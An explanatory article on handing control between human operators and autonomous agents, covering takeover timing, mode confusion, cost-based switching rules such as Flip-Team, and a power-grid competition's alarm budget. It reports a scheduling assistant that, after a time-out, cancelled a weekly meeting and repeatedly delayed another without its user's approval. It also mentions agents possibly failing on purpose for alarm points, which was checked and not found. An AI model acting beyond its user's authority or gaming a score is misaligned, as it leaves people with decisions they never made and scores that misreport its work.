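With these numbers, $g$ must be at least $12 + 20 - 15 = 17$ seconds. Ten more seconds of notice would reduce the minimum to 7 seconds, and cutting reorientation from 6 seconds to 3 would instead reduce it to 11.

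This arithmetic shows a weakness in fan-out, the usual name for the number of robots one person can keep busy:

$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{\text{time alone} + \text{time with the operator}}{\text{time with the operator}}$$

In a search-and-rescue experiment, *Plan or not* (2014) found a fan-out (the number of robots one person can manage at once) of 2.30 for robots that could plan and 1.66 for robots that could not. One person could therefore manage only about two robots, even when the robots could plan.

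Fan-out is the number of agents a person can serve if the agents take turns or can wait, but agents with deadlines may do neither. Suppose five agents each work alone for 104 seconds on average and then need the operator for 26. The fan-out is exactly 5, which matches the size of the team. If calls come at random, though, there is a 48 percent chance that another agent calls within 17 seconds of the first, and the operator misses that call. Real failures tend to come together, because a change in the weather or an unexpected intruder can affect the whole team.

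*Introducing ROADS* (2025), a study of remote operators who guide automated vehicles past road works, found that alert, rested operators could handle several requests in parallel, within limits. The paper argues that the real limits depend on how long a vehicle can go without attention and how many missed requests an organisation can accept or pass to someone else.

Passing the second call to another operator would solve the problem in the example. If that operator took the call at second 5, they could act at second 11, nine seconds before the deadline. *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (2025) proposes dividing the work this way, with a fleet manager who watches all the vehicles and forwards driving problems to remote operators. The forwarding has to be quick because it uses up part of the notice.

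With only one operator, the order of the calls matters. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) shows that answering the most important question first is best when only the person can supply the answers, each answer takes equally long and the agents have no other work. That rule doesn't ensure that deadlines are met. *Fleet-DAgger* (2022) describes an alternative by Zheng and colleagues, who estimate how soon each mobile robot will have to stop and rank the robots by that estimate. In the example, though, no order saves both agents if the operator finishes one job before starting the next.

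The operator might save both agents by making the first one safe and coming back to it later. If putting the first agent on a harmless course took only 3 seconds, the operator could turn to the other agent at second 9 and act on it at second 15. Returning to the first agent would require another 6 seconds of reorientation.

The agents can also help. In *Cooperative Queuing Policies for Effective Human-Multi-Robot Interaction* (2018), robots weigh the benefit of the operator's help against the downside of waiting, and some do not join the queue. If the second agent could tell at second 5 that the operator would be busy until second 26, it could start its fallback immediately and have 15 seconds to carry it out. *FleetAgent* (2026) instead identifies which vehicles are likely to need the operator and explains their situation, which might help the operator reorient faster.

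### The handover, step by step

A handover procedure could have six steps:

1. **Early notice.** If the agent expects trouble, it first asks the operator to watch.
2. **The call.** The display shows which agent needs help, what is wrong, how much time remains and what the agent will do if nobody answers.
3. **Holding on.** The agent keeps control until the operator takes it, and slows things down if it can.
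4. **Confirmation.** The operator takes control with a deliberate action. A sound and a change on the display confirm who is now in control.
5. **Fallback.** If nobody has responded in time, the agent carries out the safe action it announced.
6. **Return.** The agent signals that it can resume, the operator agrees, and the display confirms the change.

The evidence that early notice helps is good, at least in simulators. In *How Does Approaching a Lead Vehicle and Monitoring Request Affect Drivers' Takeover*, when the car first asked drivers to monitor the road, fewer than 2.6 percent took over before looking at it. Their takeover times ranged from 0.4 to 3.4 seconds, compared with 1.3 to 4.0 seconds without the request. The drivers had already done part of the work of taking over before the timing began, which is the purpose of early notice.

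An early signal helps only if the person perceives it. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) added a peppermint scent to the usual alarm in *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders in SAE Level 3*. Drivers reported smelling it in 8 of 13 trials when the system cued its release together with the alarm, but in only 2 of 8 when the cue came three seconds earlier. An experimenter sprayed the scent by hand and nobody measured when it reached the driver, so it may not have worked as an early warning.

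The content of the call has to be brief. *Effects of Presentation Form and Presentation Timing in AR-HUD Takeover Displays* compared showing all the information at once with adding the reason for the takeover and the required action a little later. Participants fixated on the display less often in the step-by-step version, but it also gave them less to look at, and they watched videos instead of driving. The results of Pipkorn and colleagues are a clearer guide to where the message should appear. A message on a separate panel pulls the eyes away from the scene, so an alert about a drone should probably appear beside that drone on the map.

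The operator may not need full control. Setting a waypoint for an airport drone is a partial transfer, since the path-following program still steers. If people need 8 to 10 seconds to steady a vehicle they steer themselves, the partial transfer has a large advantage, because the program has no such unsteady period. Setting a waypoint works only when the fault is in the agent's choice of destination. If the path-following program fails, the operator has to fly the drone directly or give it up.

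Pressing a button confirms that the operator accepts control, but doesn't show that they understand the situation. Feng (2026), in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, gives the example of a car that asks its driver to pause a film and look at some roadworks. The driver glances up and answers, "I'm ready." The driver may have understood the scene or may just be doing what the car asked. The car could check by asking which lane is open, but the question takes time and attention the driver needs for the manoeuvre. For drones, the command could serve as the check, since an operator who chooses a sensible waypoint has probably read the map.

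Feng also argues that the agent must know in advance how long it can wait and what it will do if the answer is unclear or never comes. For a car, the usual fallback is to slow down or stop. Gruden and colleagues cite researchers who recommend stopping automatically, without calling the driver, when the driver could hardly regain steady control in time. An airport drone that stops and hovers lets the intruder through, so its best fallback may be to keep following its own policy while another drone moves to cover the gap. If every fallback is unacceptable, Bainbridge's advice against building the system applies.

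In the study by Pipkorn and colleagues, the car announced that the autopilot was available, the driver pressed the same two buttons to return control to it, and a voice confirmed that the autopilot was active. This works for one car, but with five drones, each confirmation takes attention from the other four. A compromise between this and the airport drones' automatic return would be to announce the change and give the operator a few seconds to refuse it, as at level 6 of the automation scale.

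### Confusion over who is in control

A drawback of automatic return is that the operator may not realise it has happened. Suppose the operator sends a drone to guard the east side and turns to another problem. When the drone arrives, its policy takes over again and it flies off, so it seems to the operator to be disobeying. Human factors researchers call this mode confusion, which means that the person has a wrong idea of what the automation is doing or who is in control.

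If the operator and the agent are confused about who is in control, both may issue commands that conflict, or each may leave the job to the other so that neither acts. The second error is harder to notice because an empty stretch of log looks the same as a quiet period.

Several patterns in the log may point to confusion:

- The operator repeats a command that the system has already carried out.
- The operator commands an agent just after its policy has resumed control, and the command reverses what the policy has just done.
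- The operator confirms a takeover but gives no command before the deadline.
- The operator tries to take control of an agent that is already under manual control.

None of these is proof, because an operator may repeat a command out of impatience. A researcher can stop a few practice runs and ask the operator who is controlling each agent at that moment.

Some overlap between human and automated control is normal during a takeover. Wang and Zhou found that in 65.6 percent of takeovers with braking or steering, the driver began to act before the system switched off. If a log records only the change of control, these drivers appear to have responded later than they did.

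Wording can also cause confusion. Feng points out that "I will yield," "please look ahead" and "you can continue reading" leave the driver with different responsibilities. If a language model writes the messages, a small paraphrase could turn a request to watch the road into permission to look away. Fixed phrases seem safer for stating who is in control, even if the agent explains everything else in its own words.

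### Practice and planning

Zhang and colleagues found that people took control a second faster on their second takeover than on their first. They recommend preparing and training drivers over inventing new kinds of warning. The second takeover often came in the same session and sometimes in the same scenario, so part of the gain may come from expecting a takeover request, and that expectation fades after months without one. Practice may also do more to speed up drivers' hand movements than to get them looking at the road. In the Gothenburg study, drivers looked at the road for only 35 to 37 percent of the six seconds after each of the four takeover requests, with no sign of improvement.

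The kind of practice matters too. *Training Humans for Robust Human-Agent Teaming* (Lange, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared people who received early guidance on using an AI partner's help in a new logistics task with people who learned at their own pace. The guided group worked with the agent much more robustly and tended to score higher. Using the agent made the most difference in the highest-stakes periods of the task, though this result comes from a post hoc analysis.

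Guided practice seems a sensible way to teach operators both when to use an agent's help and how to take over when it fails, though these are different skills. Operators who explore on their own may never encounter the rare failures. An instructor can introduce these deliberately, first with one agent and plenty of notice, then with less notice, and finally with two requests to take over at once. Operators should also practise handing control back and dealing with the agent's fallback, so that they can recognise when an agent has stopped waiting for them.

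Training cannot remove the conflict between two calls five seconds apart, so the team also needs a plan. Neerincx, van der Mijn and Barnhoorn (2026), in *Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans With Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making*, offer six guidelines for planning the work of such teams:

- **Anticipation:** forecast busy periods and shortages, and share the forecast early.
- **Adaptive task allocation:** settle in advance how the agents' autonomy changes with urgency and workload.
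- **Prepared routines:** rehearse "plays", which are coordinated responses that the team can start with one instruction, as in sport.
- **Adaptable informing and performing:** adjust the amount of information, and the way the team carries out its tasks, to the time available.
- **Trust calibration:** build explanations and critical questions into the work.
- **Continuous monitoring:** track performance, cooperation and the condition of the people, and revise the plan accordingly.

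For the airport, a play might be "one drone covers the centre while the operator redirects another". When two calls arrive together, the operator could start the play with one click, which would take far less than 20 seconds. Anticipation could mean bringing in a second operator before a busy period.

The guidelines come from a literature review and two expert workshops, and Neerincx and colleagues report no experiment that tests them as a set. Following some of them also leaves less time for others. A critical question about the agent's proposal may improve the operator's judgement, but during a 15-second call it would use up time the operator needs to act. Such questions fit better into briefings and debriefings, when no agent is waiting for a response.

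## Calculating when control should change hands

Even a good handover procedure needs a rule for when to start it. The simplest is an error limit, which transfers control when the error, such as a drone's distance from its intended course, exceeds a fixed value.

Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019), in *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, tried this on a robot that a person could drive remotely or let navigate by itself. Their program compared the robot's speed with the speed an ideal planner would choose, and smoothed the difference so that brief dips didn't count. When the smoothed error exceeded 0.07 metres per second, the program switched control from the person to the robot, or from the robot to the person. The researchers had tuned this limit to best match the moments when real operators switched control in recordings. In a pilot with a few participants,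 the program still switched far too often, and they dropped it.

An error limit ignores most of what matters in deciding when to hand over control. A strong wind can push a drone off course whoever steers it, so a large error doesn't show that the other controller would do better. A robot backing out of a corner makes no progress towards its goal, but this is a bad moment to interrupt the driver. The limit also triggers a handover late. If a drone drifts off course at 2 metres per second and the operator needs 3 seconds to act, the error reaches 16 metres under a 10-metre limit. If the error hovers around the limit, control switches back and forth.

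### Comparing future costs

A better rule compares what is likely to happen next under each controller. Let $C_A$ be the expected future cost if the agent keeps control and $C_H$ the expected future cost if the person takes over. Let $S$ be the switching cost and $p$ the chance that the person acts. An attempt to transfer control is worthwhile when

$$p\,(C_A - C_H) > S$$

The difference $C_A - C_H$ is the human's cost advantage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that letting an intruder into the airport carries a penalty of 100 points. From the current position, the drones have a 30 percent chance of losing and the operator would have a 20 percent chance, so the human's advantage is 10 points. If attempting the switch carries a penalty of 4 points and the operator has a 50 percent chance of acting, the expected gain is 5 points and the attempt is worth making. If the chance of acting is only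 30 percent, the expected gain is 3 points, which is less than the penalty, so the attempt isn't worth making.

*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) describes software assistants that could, among other things, reschedule meetings for members of a research group. An early version learned which decisions to leave to its user but took no account of users who didn't answer, so it waited indefinitely while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The researchers added a five-minute time-out, after which the assistant decided for itself. One assistant then wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting because its user hadn't replied. Another followed a learned rule and delayed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

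The replacement planned ahead, and could ask the user, wait for a while and then take the decision back. If the agent waits until time $T$, the expected value of this plan is

$$\int_0^T f(t)\,[Q_H - W(t)]\,dt + [1 - F(T)]\,[Q_A - W(T)]$$

Here $f(t)$ describes how likely an answer is at each moment, and $F(T)$ is the chance of an answer by time $T$. $Q_H$ and $Q_A$ are the values of the person's decision and the agent's, taken as constant here, and $W$ is the loss from waiting. The agent should therefore wait another second only if the chance of an answer in that second, multiplied by $Q_H - Q_A$, exceeds the loss from the extra second. If the person's decision is worth 20 points more and there is a 10 percent chance of an answer in the next second, the expected gain from waiting is 2 points. If a second of delay loses 3 points, the agent should stop waiting.

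The assistants ran day and night for months and made thousands of such decisions, which Scerri and colleagues judged consistently sensible. However, these were office decisions, and users had minutes or hours to reply.

### A decision process in two layers

The calculation so far requires someone to know how well the person and the agent will perform. Balazadeh Meresht, De and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Switch Between Machines and Humans*, developed an algorithm that learns this while the team works. They define the total cost of a run of $L$ steps as

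$$\sum_{t=1}^{L} \left[ C_{\text{task}}(s_t, a_t) + C_{\text{control}}(d_t) + C_{\text{switch}}(d_{t-1} \to d_t) \right]$$

The first term is the task cost of taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. The second is the cost of having controller $d_t$ in charge, which can reflect the person's effort. The third is the cost of switching from the previous controller $d_{t-1}$, which is zero if the controller stays the same.

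Each step has two layers:

1. The switching policy looks at the state and at who had control before, and chooses a controller. The team pays for that controller and for any switch. The controller then picks an action in its own way.
2. The action changes the state of the world, and the team pays the task cost.

The switching policy has to look more than one step ahead. Suppose the machine is driving in heavy traffic, where at each step it has a 15 percent chance of hitting a car and the human would have a 5 percent chance. If hitting a car carries a penalty of 10, the expected penalty per step is 1.5 with the machine and 0.5 with the human. Human control adds 0.2 per step, and switching adds 1. If the traffic lasts one step, the total is 1.7 with the human and 1.5 with the machine, so the machine should keep control. If it lasts two steps, the totals are 2.4 and 3.0, so the human should take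 over.

Splitting the step in two also helps the algorithm learn. It counts separately how often each controller chose each action in each state and how often each action led to each new state. It sets a range of plausible values around each estimated probability, which narrows as observations accumulate. Before each run, it finds the switching policy that would perform best if the most favourable values in those ranges were true. This leads it to try controllers with few observations. If one performs badly, the new counts correct the estimate.

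The measure of success is regret, which is how much more the team pays over all its runs than it would have paid with the best switching policy from the start. With high probability, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the regret after $T$ steps is at most about

$$L\,|S|\,\sqrt{|A|\,T}$$

where $|S|$ is the number of states and $|A|$ the number of actions. Because the bound grows with the square root of $T$, the regret per step must eventually shrink towards zero. Four times as many steps halve the bound on the average.

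This guarantee applies only in the long run. The main test had about 1,875 states, 3 actions and 20,000 runs of 10 steps, which gives a bound of roughly 14.5 million. A car that hit another car at every step would have accumulated a task cost of only 2 million. The bound is therefore too loose to be useful at this scale, and the evidence that the algorithm learns quickly enough has to come from the simulation.

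The simulation was a three-lane road with other cars, stones and grass. The machine had trained only on roads without traffic. The simulated human estimated how bad it would be to enter each of the three cells ahead, with random errors, and steered for the one that seemed best. As a result, the human drove better in heavy traffic and the machine drove better on an empty road. The algorithm learned to switch control accordingly, and its regret did grow more and more slowly. But at one second per step, 20,000 runs would take a real driver more than 55 hours, and the algorithm would make its early mistakes on a real road.

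The two-layer version did about as well as UCRL2, a general-purpose learning algorithm, with one team, but clearly better with ten teams that each had a different simulated human. It did better because all ten teams could share what it had learned about the road. This could help an organisation with many operators, since the algorithm would have to learn only each new operator's habits from scratch.

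The analysis assumes that switching doesn't change how anyone acts. Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues acknowledge that people often violate this assumption. A driver who has just taken over steers unsteadily for several seconds, so the same person in the same traffic behaves differently one second after the switch than 20 seconds after it. A designer could add the time since the last switch to the state, but allowing ten possible values would multiply both the number of states and the bound by ten. *"Trust me on this"* (2025), which lets a person stop an agent and act in its place for a set number of steps, also treats both policies as fixed.

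### Flip-Team and its cost table

In the two-layer process, whoever the switching policy chooses takes control. Real operators may not act, and those in control may not want to give it up. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) accounts for both possibilities with a method called Flip-Team. The human and the agent share one cost function, and at each step each either does nothing or acts to change who is in control.

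Suppose the agent has control. Let $V_A$ be the expected future cost if it stays in control and $V_H$ the expected future cost if the human gets it. A switching move costs the human $h$ and the agent $a$. If the human tries to override without a request from the agent, control passes with probability $p$. If the agent asks and the human agrees, it passes for certain. This gives four possible costs:

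| | Agent does nothing | Agent asks to hand over |
|---|---|---|
| **Human does nothing** | $V_A$ | $V_A + a$ |
| **Human overrides** | $pV_H + (1-p)V_A + h$ | $V_H + h + a$ |

The best choice is the cell with the lowest cost. It is easier to find after subtracting $V_A$ from every cell and writing $D = V_A - V_H$ for the human's cost advantage:

| | Agent does nothing | Agent asks to hand over |
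|---|---|---|
| **Human does nothing** | $0$ | $a$ |
| **Human overrides** | $h - pD$ | $h + a - D$ |

A request that the human ignores costs $a$ and achieves nothing, so it is never the best choice. Comparing the other three cells in pairs gives three boundaries:

- Overriding costs less than leaving the agent in control when $D > h/p$.
- An agreed handover costs less than an override when $D > a/(1-p)$.
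- An agreed handover costs less than leaving the agent in control when $D > h + a$.

An override can be the best choice only if $h/p$ is no larger than $a/(1-p)$. Rearranging this gives the override threshold:

$$p \geq \frac{h}{h+a}$$

With a human switching cost of 0.3 and an agent switching cost of 0.2, the threshold is $0.3/0.5 = 0.6$. The best choice then depends on $p$ and $D$ as follows:

| Chance that the human acts | Keep the agent | Override | Agreed handover |
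|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | $D$ below 0.43 | $D$ from 0.43 to 0.67 | $D$ above 0.67 |
| 0.3 | $D$ below 0.5 | Never | $D$ above 0.5 |

Suppose $D = 0.6$. When $p$ is 0.7, an override changes the expected cost by $0.3 - 0.42 = -0.12$ and an agreed handover changes it by $0.5 - 0.6 = -0.10$, so the override is slightly better. When $p$ is 0.3, the override raises the expected cost by 0.12, while the handover still lowers it by 0.10. With an inattentive operator, the benefit of having the agent ask outweighs the extra cost of 0.2.

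The switching conditions printed in the paper don't fully match this table. They compare an override with each of the alternatives, but never compare an agreed handover with leaving the agent in control. When $p$ is 0.3, they give boundaries of 1.0 and 0.29 but omit the correct one, 0.5. The omission does no harm above the override threshold. Anyone who implements the method should compute the table's cells and take the smallest.

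When the human has control, the agent can't take it without consent. Leaving the human in control has a loss of $V_H$, and an agreed handover has a loss of $V_A + h + a$. In the example, control should return to the agent only when the agent's advantage exceeds 0.5. If neither side's advantage exceeds 0.5, an agreed handover isn't worthwhile in either direction, which prevents the back-and-forth switching that an error limit can produce.

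### How Flip-Team did in simulation

Banik and Hovakimyan tested the method on a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, that had to descend to a target height. Each run had 30 steps of a tenth of a second. The "human" was a formula that corrected errors quickly at a high cost, and the agent was a similar formula that corrected them slowly and more cheaply. The chance that the human would act was 0.3 for the first 9 steps, 0.7 for the next 13 and 0.4 for the last 8. These are the average results of 1,000 runs:

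| Rule | Total cost | Switches per run | Time under human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip-Team | 40.5 | 1.8 | 56% |
| Always human | 43.2 | 0 | 100% |
| Always agent | 45.6 | 0 | 0% |
| Error limit | 55.3 | 0.92 | 41% |

Flip-Team's costs were about 6 percent lower than under constant human control and 11 percent lower than under constant agent control. The paper's conclusion reports savings of 35 and 47 percent, which these costs don't support.

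The error limit did worse than never switching at all. Banik and Hovakimyan attribute this to unnecessary switches, but the error limit switched only about half as often as Flip-Team, so bad timing seems a better explanation. In this test, switching costs grow with the square of the error, so 0.3 and 0.2 are the costs when the squared error is 1, and doubling the error quadruples them. With an error limit, the system calls for the human exactly when the error is large, and it does so near the start of the run, when the simulated human is least likely to respond.

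Flip-Team's behaviour is also puzzling. Banik and Hovakimyan describe the human as trying to override throughout the early part of the run, when $p$ was 0.3, but by their own threshold an override can't be the best choice when $p$ is below 0.6. The cost of 40.5 may therefore not be the lowest the table allows.

A companion paper, *Flip-Team* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026), studies handovers in keeping a simulated car in its lane. With calculated handovers, the bound on the worst-case cost was about 19 percent lower than with constant agent control but only about 1 percent lower than with constant human control. The human's switching cost was twice the agent's, which put the override threshold at 0.67. Since $p$ was only 0.6, an override was never worthwhile, and any gain had to come from agreed handovers. If the human is nearly always the better controller, leaving the human in charge gives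 almost the same result, at least until the human gets tired.

### Estimating how likely an operator is to override

To use the threshold, a designer needs a value for $p$. Banik and Hovakimyan propose to count. For each point in the task, they take the runs in which the agent had control and hadn't asked for help, and divide the number of overrides by the number of those runs. To follow changes within a run, they update the estimate at every step:

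$$\hat{p}_k = \lambda\,\hat{p}_{k-1} + (1 - \lambda)\,x_k$$

Here $x_k$ is 1 if the operator overrides at step $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ sets how slowly the estimate changes. With $\lambda = 0.9$ and an estimate of 0.5, an override raises the estimate to 0.55 and a step without one lowers it to 0.45. If the estimate falls below the threshold, the system shouldn't rely on an override and could alert the operator, which would use some of the attention budget. Flip-Team received the true values of $p$ in the quadrotor test, so this estimator wasn't tested.

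The count has a more basic problem, because good operators don't override an agent that is doing well. Suppose an agent does well at 90 of 100 moments and fails at the other 10, and an operator overrides it at 8 of the failures and 2 of the other moments. The count gives $p = 0.1$, which suggests an inattentive operator, but the chance of an override when one is needed is 0.8. The system might then send alerts to an operator who needs none. To estimate that chance correctly, a designer has to count overrides only when the agent is failing, for example by planting failures.

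*Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava, 2024) estimates the chance of intervention from human participants who supervised a simulated robot picking objects off grocery shelves. The robot could try by itself or ask for help, and the person could interrupt it before an attempt. The fitted model treats trust as a hidden state, either high or low, that changes with the robot's actions and results. Most participants were more likely to intervene when trust was low, particularly when obstacles made the object hard to reach, so a single fixed $p$ for each operator would miss the effects of both trust and task difficulty.

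The robot's best choice depends on how often the person interrupts. A successful attempt earned 3 points, a failure lost 4, a request for help earned 1 and an interruption earned nothing. Suppose the robot succeeds 80 percent of the time. If the person never interrupts, an attempt earns $0.8 \times 3 - 0.2 \times 4 = 1.6$ points on average, more than the 1 point for asking. If the person interrupts half of all attempts, the average falls to 0.8 points, and the robot should ask. The full policy also accounts for how each choice affects later trust. In a second experiment with people, it outperformed the best policy that ignored trust.

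### Costs, operators and delays in practice

Flip-Team requires switching costs in the same units as the task cost, and nobody has measured them for a real operator. The results are sensitive to these costs. If the human's switching cost is 0.6 instead of 0.3, the override threshold rises from 0.6 to 0.75. The assumption that switching costs grow with the square of the error is also doubtful, because it sets the cost to zero when the drone is exactly on course, even though turning away from another drone still takes the operator's attention. The two parties might also weigh the cost differently, because a person may care more about effort than the designer does. *Flip Co-op* (2025), an earlier version of the method, covers goals that don't fully match.

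The override threshold depends on a questionable assumption. The cost table adds $h$ for an override whether or not control changes hands. This is reasonable in the companion paper, where $p$ is the chance that an attempt succeeds. In the quadrotor paper, however, $p$ is the chance that the human acts at all, and a person who does nothing spends no effort on switching. If $h$ is added only when the human acts, the override cell becomes $p(h - D)$. An override is then better than keeping the agent in control whenever $D$ exceeds $h$, however small $p$ is, so the threshold of 0.6 no longer applies. With $p = 0.3$, the override would be the best choice for $D$ between 0.3 and about 0.59. Designers should settle what $p$ means before relying on the threshold.

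In the table, an operator always responds when the agent asks, even one with only a 30 percent chance of acting alone. Real operators sometimes miss the request. If $q$ is the chance that the operator answers, the handover cell becomes $h + a - qD$. With $q = 0.8$, the value of $D$ above which handing over beats keeping the agent in control rises from 0.5 to 0.63 for the inattentive operator. For the operator with $p = 0.7$, an agreed handover beats an override only when $D$ exceeds 2, instead of 0.67, because asking now raises the chance that the person acts only from 0.7 to 0.8.

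The most serious problem is that the simulated operator takes control much faster than drivers do. With $p = 0.7$, an override takes 0.14 seconds on average, but drivers need an average of 2.72 seconds just to make their first move in a takeover. A whole quadrotor run lasts only 3 seconds. To produce an average delay of 2.72 seconds with steps of a tenth of a second, $p$ would have to be about 0.04. The table would then list agreed handovers instead of overrides, but only because agreed handovers take no time in the model.

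A fairer calculation would keep the agent in control during the delay, then add a penalty for the unsteady seconds after the person takes over. $V_H$ would be the cost of a person taking over several seconds from now, when the situation may be worse. This would often favour calling the person earlier, and sometimes not calling them. *AURA* (2026), a study of robots that navigate city streets, shows that even a modest correction can change results. In replayed scenes, lengthening takeovers from a fifth of a second to between 1 and 3 seconds reduced their number but increased the time under human control.

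### Switching rules tried with people

After the failed pilot, Chiou and colleagues built a second program that still switched control when the error was large, but not while the robot was reversing, because the driver was then probably getting out of trouble. It used fuzzy logic, which replaces a sharp limit with overlapping grades such as "medium" and "large".

Sixteen people drove a simulated robot through a maze. Sensor noise sometimes interfered with the robot's navigation, and a puzzle sometimes distracted the person. When both the person and the program could switch control, a run took 374 seconds on average. The same people had averaged 418 seconds seven months earlier, when only they could switch control, so part of the gain may come from practice. The program made only 1.3 of the 13.6 switches in an average run.

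The results were less encouraging with a real robot in an office building. Twelve people, eight of whom had taken part before, searched rooms for victims (stuffed toys) and hazard signs, in a varied order of conditions:

| Who could switch control | Average time | Switches per run |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody, the person drove throughout | 366 s | 0 |
| The person | 328 s | 9.1 |
| The person and the program | 350 s | 15.1 |

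People who could switch for themselves were significantly faster than people who had to drive throughout. Having the program switch as well brought no significant gain in speed over either condition. Some operators drove closer to a hazard sign to read it, and the program classified this as a lack of progress. It switched to autonomous navigation, the operator took control back, and control kept passing between them. Runs in which the program switched more often also took longer. These conflicts may have wasted time, or slower drivers may have triggered the program more often.

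In *SAPS*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) left the decision of when to switch control entirely to the operator. Their agent was a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. In the takeover version, the person had full control of the arm's movement while pressing the controls, and the agent resumed as soon as the person let go. In tests with a real arm and 13 people, this version succeeded in 77.4 percent of attempts, compared with 34.5 percent when people worked alone and 8.3 percent when the agent did. People were in control for 44 percent of the time and reported a lower workload than when they worked alone.

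In simulation, 14 people succeeded in 65.5 percent of attempts with takeovers and 44.0 percent alone, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. A version that averaged the person's command and the agent's did no better there than the person alone, probably because one task required people to push steadily against the agent's actions. The study used tasks on which the agent nearly always failed, so we can learn little from it about an agent that fails once in a hundred attempts. Each person watched a single arm for less than a minute at a time and never had to notice a failure while busy with something else.

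So far, letting an attentive person decide has given the best results on real hardware. That rule doesn't extend to five drones, because the operator can't judge a drone that nobody is watching. A calculation like Flip-Team's could identify the drone that would benefit most from human control and propose a switch. Chiou and colleagues suggest that the operator and the program should be able to negotiate, so that an operator in the middle of a manoeuvre could refuse to give up control and the program could insist on a switch in an emergency.

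## Deciding when the agent should call the operator

A calculation may show that the operator would do better than the agent, but an operator who is busy elsewhere won't know this unless the agent calls. A late call leaves no time to act, and an operator who gets too many calls starts to ignore them. If the agent fails without calling, the operator can no longer assume that silence means things are going well.

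Needless calls outnumber useful ones because failures are rare. Suppose an agent is heading for failure in 10 of every 1,000 minutes. It calls the operator in 9 of those 10 minutes, but also in 5 percent of the other 990. The operator gets 9 useful calls and about 50 needless ones, so only about 15 percent of the calls are useful.

An attention budget limits how often an agent may call the operator, so it must save its calls for the moments that matter most. The idea comes from a power-grid competition described in *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021).

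### The power-grid competition

RTE, the company that runs France's high-voltage grid, has organised competitions since 2019 in which entrants submit agents to operate a simulated grid. An agent can reroute power by switching lines or changing the connections inside a substation, which costs little. It can also change how much each power plant produces, which costs more. A line that stays overloaded for about 15 minutes disconnects and shifts its load onto other lines, which can start a chain of failures. The run ends in a blackout as soon as some customers lose power.

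The 2021 edition drew 100 participants. Its grid had 36 substations, and a program called the opponent disconnected one line at a time, about once a day, for two to eight hours. The organisers scored the agents on 24 simulated weeks, in five-minute steps. They expected people to stay in charge of real grids for the foreseeable future, so they also wanted agents that could warn an operator.

At any step, the agent could send an alarm that named one of three areas of the grid. The operator's remaining attention $\alpha_t$ then changed as follows:

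$$\alpha_{t+1} = \begin{cases} \alpha_t - 1 & \text{if the agent sends an alarm} \\ \min(3,\; \alpha_t + 1.5/288) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A day has 288 steps, so the budget regains 1.5 units a day, up to a maximum of 3. Each alarm uses one unit, which takes 16 hours to recover. An agent that uses a full budget on three alarms in quick succession must wait 16 hours to send another and two days for the budget to refill.

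The budget limits the agent's alarms without deducting points for them. An agent with a full budget gains nothing by saving alarms, because the budget can't grow further. The only drawback of using one is the risk of running out if several emergencies follow within a day or so.

Marot and colleagues wanted the operator to have about 35 minutes to study the problem. An alarm counted only if the agent sent it between 10 and 60 minutes before the blackout. If $d$ is the number of minutes between the alarm and the blackout, the alarm score for a simulated week is

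$$S = \begin{cases} 100 & \text{no blackout} \\ 100\left(1 - \dfrac{|35 - d|}{25}\right) F & \text{blackout after a valid alarm} \\ -200 & \text{blackout without a valid alarm} \end{cases}$$

The factor $F$ is 1 if the alarm was for the right area and 0.67 if it wasn't. If the agent sent several valid alarms, the best one counted.

An alarm 20 minutes ahead is 15 minutes from the ideal, so it earns $100 \times (1 - 15/25) = 40$ points for the right area and about 27 for the wrong one. However, the results that Marot and colleagues published don't follow this formula. They fit a version that squares the fraction, which gives $100 \times (1 - (15/25)^2) = 64$ points for the right area and 43 for the wrong one:

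| Alarm before the blackout | As printed, right area | As printed, wrong area | Squared, right area | Squared, wrong area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 20 | 13 | 36 | 24 |
| 20 minutes | 40 | 27 | 64 | 43 |
| 35 minutes | 100 | 67 | 100 | 67 |
| 45 minutes | 60 | 40 | 84 | 56 |

The squared version penalizes poor timing less. In both versions, a perfectly announced blackout earns no more than avoiding one, so an agent can't gain alarm points by failing on purpose. Marot and colleagues checked the two best agents' failures for signs that they were deliberate and found none. The alarm score made up 30 percent of the total, and the rest was based on the cost of running the grid.

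### What the entrants achieved

The winning agent scored 57.45 overall and 51.94 for its alarms, and the runner-up scored 47.63 and 31.17. Each got through 16 of the 24 weeks without a blackout. The winner sent a valid alarm before five of its eight failures and the runner-up before four of its eight, between 15 and 45 minutes ahead.

The points imply that eight of these nine alarms named the wrong area. Random guessing among three areas would have been right about three times, so an operator would have done better to ignore the area named in the message.

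The other seven failures received the 200-point penalty. In six of them, the agent's best alarm came 10 minutes before the blackout, which was too late to count. Marot and colleagues note that such failures often came right after the opponent had disconnected an important high-voltage line. In the seventh, the runner-up sent its last alarm 75 minutes before the blackout and then ran out of budget.

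When a line became overloaded, the winning agent searched for a sequence of up to four actions that would relieve it, tested the best candidates in simulation, and sent an alarm only if none of them worked. The runner-up checked for overloads and disconnected lines to decide whether to send an alarm, and reacted quickly to any overload. It sent 0.78 alarms a day, compared with 0.63 for the winner, and had too little budget for another alarm 10 percent of the time, compared with 1.5 percent for the winner.

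Some of the good timing was luck. In two of the simulated weeks, both agents sent their last alarm about 35 to 45 minutes before the blackout and then had no budget left for more. Marot and colleagues think the agents would probably have sent more alarms if they could.

Marot and colleagues also tried a simple alarm rule on two other agents over 24 simulated months. The rule sent an alarm when one line was out of service and another was overloaded. It gave a valid warning in 14 of the 24 months for an agent that never acted, but in only 10 for an expert program that tried to fix problems, because it wasted alarms on overloads that the program then solved. A better rule, which also simulated the loss of each line that the opponent might attack, raised the totals to 21 and 13 respectively.

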